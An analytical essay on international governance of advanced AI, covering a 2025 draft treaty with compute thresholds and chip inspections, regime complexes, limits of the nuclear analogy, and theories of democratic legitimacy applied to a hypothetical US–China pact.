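### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher and his three co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe. They start from the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with present methods would lead to human extinction. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards it, potentially for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

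The main rule concerns the total amount of computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations with numbers.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

By the paper's estimates, the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as much computation as the upper threshold allows. The members could keep using that model but could not train another on that scale.

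To enforce the thresholds, the members would find existing AI chips and bring them into monitored facilities. Any concentration of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together sold for about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in one of these facilities. Intelligence agencies and police would search for hidden chips using sales records, power consumption, surprise inspections and informers. The members would also track every new chip from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips until secure devices on the chips could do some of the inspectors' work.

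The draft needs both limits. If each H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in practice, 16 of them reach 10^22 operations in about a week, so someone with a permitted private cluster could soon break the rule on approval unnoticed. The same cluster would need about two years to reach 10^24, though ten clusters could do it in about ten weeks if their owner could link them efficiently. The limit on private clusters would therefore slow a secret project, but the draft still relies on searches to find one that uses many small sites.

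The draft also restricts research, since better training methods would let developers build more capable systems without crossing the thresholds. It would prohibit work that advances towards superintelligence or helps people evade verification. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Compliance with these restrictions is much harder to verify than the location of chips, since a few people can develop an idea without a large building or unusual materials. The restrictions could also hinder useful science, because a more efficient training method might improve a medical model as well as a dangerous one. A narrow ban would be easier to evade, while a broad one would require governments to supervise much ordinary research.

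Scher and colleagues suggest offering states outside the agreement rewards such as security and access to AI infrastructure, then using sanctions and export controls if necessary. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a project by other means, much as Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to do without a treaty.

The proposed agreement would take effect in stages. The order would matter, as it did in the American plan of 1946, because each step might expose one side before the other. Counting chips would leave the United States and China free to continue the race if talks failed. A halt would require the United States to give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, and China to give up its chance to overtake.

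The draft makes most sense to a government that believes the winner of the race would lose control of what it had built. In the earlier model of breakout, W was the value of lasting dominance. If both governments thought that superintelligence would destroy its owner too, W would be lower than the value of a failed agreement, and neither would want to break out to build it. They would lose their strongest reason to cheat, though they might still do so to build somewhat better commercial or military systems. Trump seems to believe the opposite, since he said in November 2026 that "Whoever wins SI wins".

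Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for their plan. Chan, quoted in The Straits Times, called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The draft's thresholds may also have loosened since 2025.

### An order without a hegemon, or joint rule by two?

The draft's Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could admit other countries with great power or special influence over AI. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, and they say it reflects the existing distribution of power.

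Under this proposal, neither of the two leading countries would be a hegemon over the other. Both would accept the same thresholds, which neither could raise alone, and each could check the other using its own intelligence services as well as the common inspectors. The strongest states would have to give up more than they do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since they could not carry out the research and large training runs that they forbid to others.

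An AI agreement controlled by the United States and China would subject every other country to their joint rule. Brazil or India, for example, could not vote on the thresholds that governed its researchers, and would face sanctions if it refused to join. Washington and Beijing could also agree to loosen the rules for everybody, or to grant an exception that only their own companies could use. A limit that both must agree to change is more secure than one that either can change alone, but other members would have no reliable way to hold the two to it.

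The rules would also start from an unequal position, because American and Chinese companies would keep the most capable models and most of the computing power. Other countries might receive access, but the council could threaten to withdraw it. In 2026 Trump already described the United States and China as the only leading players in AI. The Chinese economist Cui Fan, quoted in Global Times, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage. That arrangement would be closer to American hegemony with Chinese help.

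Adding the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan to the council would give it members with the power to obstruct, because they could withhold machines, chips and materials. But all four depend on the United States for some of their security, so China would probably count them as American votes. China also does not accept that Taiwan is a state. Also adding India and Brazil might make the council look fairer to China, although these countries have less control over the supply of chips. If important changes required the consent of the United States, China and a majority of the other members, neither the two powers nor the other members could rewrite the limits by themselves. Decisions would then be slower, which Scher and colleagues want to avoid.

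### Several overlapping bodies

An alternative is a regime complex, a set of overlapping agreements and organisations with no single body in charge. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, argued in 2024 that governments were more likely to develop one for AI than to create a single world institution. The UN bodies and the US–China dialogue already fit this description, as does the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. The convention is legally binding on the states that join, but it leaves out national defence.

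A regime complex can begin before the great powers agree on everything, and it can survive the failure of one part. Nuclear control works partly this way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets the main rule, the IAEA inspects, and exporting countries coordinate their controls in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The IAEA's work continued after New START expired.

The nuclear bodies support a definite rule against building weapons, but the AI bodies have no comparable rule, and more meetings would not create one. Governments might also choose whichever body suited them, for instance by citing a Chinese-led organisation to dispute a UN report, and each organisation might leave the most difficult question to another.

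The two approaches could be combined. The United States and China might agree on one narrow limit, such as a ceiling on training runs. The UN panel could advise on where to set it, and countries that make chip-manufacturing equipment could control exports of that equipment. This would give other states more influence than the 2025 draft does, but the two powers would still have to agree, since no other country could compel either of them to obey the ceiling.

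### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The comparison with nuclear weapons is most useful for advanced chips, which, like fissile material, are difficult to make and come from only a few producers. It is less useful for the companies that own the chips, the speed of AI development and the ease of copying a finished model.

Companies already run many nuclear power stations under IAEA safeguards, so private ownership is not a completely new problem. But nuclear companies do not usually make the weapons that governments want to limit, or sell them to millions of customers. An AI limit would directly restrict the main product of some very valuable companies, which would have a strong reason to oppose it or seek exemptions. Enriched uranium also has to cross a border before a foreign government can put it in a bomb, while a company can rent a data centre on another continent and receive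 only the finished model.

Negotiations may also be too slow. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks took two and a half years, but the definition of a missile silo did not need to change in that time. If the computation needed for a given AI ability fell by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example, a threshold proposed at the start of such talks would be about 16 times too high by the time they ended. Scher and colleagues argue that delay would also make verification harder, because chips would spread and AI systems might speed up AI research. The risk of delay is a good reason to prepare inspections early, though it could also lead governments to rush into a badly designed agreement.

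The most serious difference between AI and nuclear technology is that AI is easier to copy. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which then needed years to build a working enrichment plant. Someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in May 2026 that the best of these open models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

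The four-month lag is a reason not to limit only the leading companies. If American law stopped the leading closed developers while others continued, open models might match them within months. A common limit would not necessarily fail that quickly, because open developers partly learn from the leaders and would have to stop at the same threshold. The agreement would have to cover open developers too, and it would have to come before anyone published a model that was already too dangerous. No government could recall the file once thousands of people had copied it, so inspectors could not keep account of it as they can of plutonium in a warehouse.

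## Whether such arrangements need democratic legitimacy

Because anyone can copy an open AI model, a limit on AI agreed by the United States and China would have to apply in other countries too. Most of the people living under it, including nearly everyone in China, would have had no say in it. That could make the limit fragile, if governments keep a promise mainly when voters and parliaments support it. It could also make the limit unjust, however long it lasted. Evidence from past agreements can help show whether a limit would last, but it cannot settle what would give anyone the right to impose it.

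### Whether democracies keep their promises longer

Ikenberry believes democracies are more credible partners partly because they are open. Opposition parties, courts and newspapers can expose a secret weapons programme, so other states detect it sooner. But democracies can also keep large programmes secret. The United States spent about $2 billion on the first atomic bombs while most of Congress did not know what the money was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president.

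Ratification, the formal approval of a treaty, may also help an agreement last. An American president who needs two-thirds of the Senate has to persuade members of the other party, who may then defend the treaty under later presidents. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), Julian Nyarko compared American agreements from 1982 to 2012 and found that those approved by two-thirds of the Senate outlasted those based on ordinary legislation. Presidents may seek a two-thirds vote for promises they already expect to keep, so the vote itself may explain only part of the difference.

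Ratification does much less to stop a president from leaving a treaty. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, and later presidents withdrew from both without asking it. It never approved SALT II, the 1979 agreement on long-range missiles and bombers, yet the United States and the Soviet Union largely kept to its limits until 1986. The need for ratification can also prevent a limit from taking effect. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions.

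Leaders may also lose support at home when they break a promise, which political scientists call an audience cost. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz described an invasion of one foreign country by another to a sample of Americans. About 33 percent of those who read that the president stayed out disapproved, compared with 49 percent of those who read that the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The experiment concerned a threat, however, and voters may care less about a technical limit on warheads or chips.

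Autocrats can face audience costs too. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that these depend on whether somebody can punish the leader. In some single-party states, senior officials can remove a leader who embarrasses the country, and she found that threats from such states were about as credible as those from democracies. Threats from personal dictatorships were less credible. This suggests that a Chinese promise is more credible when the party's leaders share power than when one man dominates them.

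Most of the statistical evidence on promises between states comes from military alliances, because there are many of them and wars test them. Kurt Gaubatz's *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations* (1996) found that alliances between democracies lasted longer than others, including those between a democracy and an autocracy. Brett Ashley Leeds and her co-authors found that states honoured about three-quarters of the alliance promises that wars tested between 1816 and 1944. Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) reported that democracies were less likely than other states to break these promises, while great powers were more likely to do so.

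Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch concluded the opposite in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). They found that democracies were less likely to join an ally's war, and argued that elections bring in leaders who do not share their predecessors' commitments. The studies partly measure different things. Leeds checked what each treaty required, which matters because an ally that stays out of a war breaks no promise if the treaty did not cover that war.

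Repeated changes of government could end an agreed limit even if each new government would probably keep it. Suppose each election has a 50 percent chance of bringing in a new party, and a new party has a 20 percent chance of leaving the agreement. The agreement then has a 90 percent chance of surviving each election and about a 59 percent chance of surviving five. If both members are democracies of this kind, its chance of surviving five elections in each falls to about 35 percent. If leaving also required a vote in the legislature, and this reduced a new party's chance of leaving to 5 percent, the agreement's chance of surviving those ten elections would be about 78 percent.

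Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel tested this concern in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), using alliances from 1919 to 1989. When a leader with a different base of support took power in an autocracy, its alliances were more likely to end early. They found no such effect in democracies. American arms control looks less steady, since presidents who had replaced a rival party's president withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and the 2015 agreement with Iran.

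An alliance joins states against a common danger, whereas an arms limit has to restrain states that may threaten each other. The alliance studies are therefore better evidence about an agreement among friendly democracies than about one between the United States and China. They give no strong reason to think that a mixed pact would be much more stable for having one democratic member.

Public support can help create a limit. Deudney's *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* describes how fear of radioactive fallout helped bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere. But governments can ignore public opinion when they think security is at stake. Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog (2020) found that about 75 percent of Japanese people wanted their country to join the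 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, but Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, has not joined.

Survey experiments give some idea of what makes people accept an international body. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg (2019) ran one in four countries, varying how they described such bodies. Good procedures and good results each improved respondents' opinion of a body, though fewer of these qualities mattered for security bodies than for economic ones.

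*Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2021) reports two experiments that tested messages about such organisations on almost 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Criticism changed opinions more than praise did, and messages from governments and campaign groups had more effect than messages from the organisations themselves. A government that wanted to leave an AI agreement could therefore probably turn many of its citizens against the inspectors. The experiments measured what people thought of an organisation shortly after reading about it, not whether popular organisations last longer.

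### A coalition of democracies for AI

If democracies are most reliable in dealing with one another, they might begin by agreeing on AI among themselves. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI developer Anthropic, proposed such a coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, help defend one another against hostile uses of AI, and refuse to use it for repression. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs.

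The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards. Members would try to reward countries for joining and put those outside at a disadvantage, hoping that the whole world would eventually join. Amodei mainly fears that an autocracy will lead in AI. He thinks a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War, and that AI could make repression permanent. Anthropic would gain commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, but this does not make the argument wrong.

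Governments have adopted parts of the idea without limiting it to democracies. Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put a proposal to Trump and other leaders at a G7 lunch in June, with no binding result. In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The signatories included Japan, India and Britain, but also Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies.

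Members of the U.S.-led AI pact promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reports that many observers see the declaration as an effort to build a bloc without China. The choice of members suggests that Washington cares more about chips, money and location than about elections. According to VOA, China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groups.

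The most serious criticism of the coalition is that it leaves out the rival whose restraint matters most. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that inspectors need access to the places where the dangers are, and that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government. He points out that governments designed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA safeguards for rivals as well as friends. The nuclear regime is a less inclusive model than he suggests, because its obligations are unequal, but it did include both superpowers.

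Ryan also notes that poorer countries appear in Amodei's plan mainly as recipients of benefits. He thinks democracies weaken their claim to make rules when they exclude others from drafting them. The point has some force, since a coalition could give every member a vote and still govern outsiders who have none.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) partly answered the criticism about rivals. Amodei now wanted developers to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up. Companies would first admit outside evaluators. Those in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, where this was possible and they could verify compliance. He thought "even an extra year or two" before the most dangerous abilities arrived could greatly reduce the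 risk.

The coalition could gain only limited time by itself. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, as Scher and colleagues guess, and China continues at full speed. If the Americans stop, China catches up in six months. They could stay ahead for a year by working at half speed, but whatever their pace, China would reach any given ability about six months after they would have reached it at full speed. A delay of a year or more would therefore require a larger lead or Chinese restraint.

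Amodei also wants the larger lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he urged democracies to keep it "as large as possible" and to control chips more tightly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that no slowdown should let China overtake them. A large lead might give the coalition time for safety work and something to bargain with. It would also give China more reason to fear a breakout and speed up its own work.

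Several critics raise this danger. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Amodei overlooks the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against shared threats.

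In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States seek a mutual deal by threatening to restrict trade. On this view, the coalition could help persuade China to accept a common limit but could not replace that limit. The threat would be credible only if China believed that the restrictions would end once it accepted the limit. A coalition that also aimed to stay as far ahead as possible would find that hard to promise.

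### What gives a body the right to bind people

A hypothetical case helps in comparing theories of legitimate authority. Suppose the United States and China ban AI training runs above a certain size and the publication of the most capable open models. They agree to sell advanced chips only to countries that enforce both bans. The US Congress approves the pact, and so does China's National People's Congress, whose delegates are not freely elected. Brazil, a democracy of more than 200 million people, has no vote on the pact and must comply or lose its supply of advanced chips.

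Such a country would have much to lose. Gomes cites a survey that found public cloud facilities in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. Governments elsewhere can still download an open model and adapt it on ordinary servers, without depending on a foreign company. A ban on publishing the most capable models would limit that option.

The democratic theorist Robert Dahl doubted that any international organisation could be democratic. In *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999), he argued that citizens already have little control over their own government's foreign policy because the issues are remote and complicated. International bodies are even more remote, and each person's vote counts for less because there are more voters. He thought such bodies were systems of bargaining among officials and political leaders.

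Dahl thought countries could still join international organizations, but he wanted governments to admit the loss of democracy and weigh it against the benefits. On his view, the pact would remain undemocratic even if Brazil joined, but it might be justified if it prevented a catastrophe. Dahl is honest about the loss, but he gives little help in deciding how much is acceptable, or whether two governments may make that decision for a third.

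Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist who studies the European Union, thinks critics hold international bodies to a democratic ideal that no country meets. In *Is There a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?* (2004), he pointed out that democracies routinely give power to unelected officials, such as judges and central bankers. He regards the EU as legitimate because elected governments control its main decisions, its powers are narrow, and its budget is small.

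This is a good defence of an expert panel that adjusts a threshold within fixed bounds. But *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains that delegation works because those who delegate can monitor the body and take the power back. American voters could do this to some extent through Congress. Chinese citizens have no comparable control over their government, and Brazil would have delegated nothing. Moravcsik's argument would cover Brazil only if its elected government had joined freely.

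In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a standard of legitimacy for a world in which many states are undemocratic. They argued that the consent of governments is not sufficient, since an autocrat's consent may not reflect what the people want and a weak state may have little choice. They also thought that requiring global democracy would rule out every feasible institution.

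They ask instead whether an institution avoids serious violations of basic human rights, does more good than the feasible alternatives, and broadly follows its own rules and goals. They also require it to have the continuing consent of democratic states and to give outsiders enough information to challenge its work, including its account of its own purpose.

The pact could meet much of this standard. It would do more good than the alternatives if it prevented a disaster that a looser agreement would not. It would lack integrity if Washington and Beijing secretly exempted their own companies. The main difficulty is the consent of democracies, because the United States would have consented but Brazil would not have. If most other democracies also objected, the pact would fail the standard. The standard is less clear if Japan and Germany accepted the bans while Brazil and India refused.

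Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in your life. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness depends on the master's will. Rost notes that for Pettit, a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they have "equally shared control" over it.

By this standard, the pact would wrong Brazilians even if the two powers never abused it. The two powers could raise the threshold for themselves or stop chip sales to Brazil over an unrelated quarrel, and Brazilians could do nothing about it. But without a pact, Brazilians would also be exposed to whichever country or company built the most powerful AI. Pettit's idea is therefore a reason to prefer whichever arrangement leaves the least uncontrolled power over them, and to let third countries challenge decisions,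 rather than a simple reason to reject the limit.

Demoicracy is an attempt to combine common rule with separate peoples. Kalypso Nicolaïdis, who developed the idea for the European Union, describes it as "a Union of peoples who govern together, but not as one". Each people takes part through its own institutions and keeps control over what it has agreed to share. A global demoicracy would therefore have no single world electorate that could outvote a people such as the Brazilians.

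Brazil's parliament would therefore have to approve the bans and be able to withdraw that approval. This respects Brazilians better than the original pact does, but it weakens the limit if a country can leave and then train whatever it likes. China's participation is also a problem, because a demoicracy needs each people to control its own government, and even a referendum in Brazil would not give the people of China a say.

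Eva Erman and Markus Furendal applied democratic theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022). They criticise writers who judge AI governance only by whether it prevents bad outcomes. In their view, legitimacy also depends on how decisions are made and requires a democratic minimum. They conclude that much of today's global AI governance falls short.

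An expert panel could not make up for this in the pact. The philosopher David Estlund, Rost reports, warns against inferring that people have the right to be in charge because they are experts. Experts may know how much computation makes a model dangerous, but setting the bans would also mean deciding how much medical research or economic growth to give up for safety. Erman and Furendal hold that the people affected need some share in choosing those aims before they leave the details to specialists.

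| Standard | The pact as described | Most useful change |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl | Undemocratic, though perhaps worth the loss | Open debate about the loss in every country that has elections |
| Moravcsik | Acceptable for Americans at best | Free accession by elected governments, with narrow powers for the panel |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Depends on whether other democracies consent | Published reasons and data that outside critics can use |
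| Pettit | Fails, even if the two powers behave well | Votes for third countries and an independent body to hear their complaints |
| Demoicracy | Fails for Brazil and China | Approval through each people's own institutions |
| Erman and Furendal | Fails | A wider body to choose the aims, with experts limited to the details |

Full democratic consent cannot be a condition for starting such an arrangement. If it were, no limit could include China, and the people the condition was meant to protect would remain exposed to an unrestricted race. This is why Buchanan and Keohane's standard is the most useful. But it could also excuse too much, since two powers can always claim that the danger leaves no time to consult anyone.

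A time limit could make that excuse harder to use. The United States and China could bind themselves permanently and apply the chip rule to other countries for, say, three years. The rule would then lapse for those countries unless a majority of them had accepted it, which would give the two powers a reason to offer them votes and access to AI. The rule might lapse while the danger remained, but the powers could reduce that risk by opening negotiations at once and keeping the obligations light enough for most countries to accept.

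### Nuclear command and popular control

The pact looks less undemocratic when compared with how nuclear states already make their gravest decision. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), Dahl argued that citizens of democracies had in practice left nuclear strategy to a small group of leaders and experts. He compared this to guardianship, or rule by people who supposedly know best. In Rost's summary, Dahl objected that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than any identifiable group has ever shown. An expert on missiles, for example, has no special knowledge of how many deaths could justify launching one.

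In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, argues that the president's sole control of nuclear weapons takes away Congress's constitutional power to declare war, which it last used in June 1942. She also reads the right to bear arms as a way of spreading the decision to fight across the population. State governors could refuse to supply their militias in 1812, but a nuclear strike needs so few people that the public has no similar chance to refuse.

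Deudney shares this view, writing that building and maintaining nuclear arsenals has made states "monarchic and despotic", more secretive and less accountable to their citizens. Limits that made the weapons slower to launch could return some power to elected bodies. Congress declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, but it could not debate and vote in the minutes before a missile lands. If an arsenal took even two days to reassemble, there would be time for a vote, and Deudney's correlative constitutionalism could require one.

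Approving a budget for deterrence is different from agreeing to a particular war. A defender of the present system can argue that Americans elect the president and Congress pays for the weapons every year, and that in that sense voters have delegated the decision, much as they delegate interest rates to a central bank. But a legislature cannot undo a nuclear launch the way it can correct a central bank's mistakes.

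Popular control would not necessarily make nuclear use less likely. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would kill 100,000 civilians and spare about 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60 percent approved. People answering a survey do not have to live with the result, and members of Congress might be more careful. But the main argument for a congressional vote is that a decision this large belongs to more than one person. The delay and the need for a second consent would probably improve safety more than the voters' opinions would.

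The argument is weaker in autocracies, where a legislature that never defies the ruler adds little popular control. A recessed arsenal would still limit what the ruler could do secretly or hastily. Preparing an attack would also involve more people, and some of them might refuse or warn others.

AI could also remove the need for other people's cooperation in conventional war. Amodei warns that an automated army of drones might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would question. He suggests that a court or legal review panel could hold an off switch, which would be a form of concurrent authority. The understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement is much weaker, since a president acting alone would satisfy it.

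If the United States and China each required a second body to approve the use of such weapons, Americans would gain some control over their own government, but the Chinese would gain it only if their second body could refuse in practice. Brazilians would be safer if fewer wars began on one person's order, but they would still have no vote in either country.
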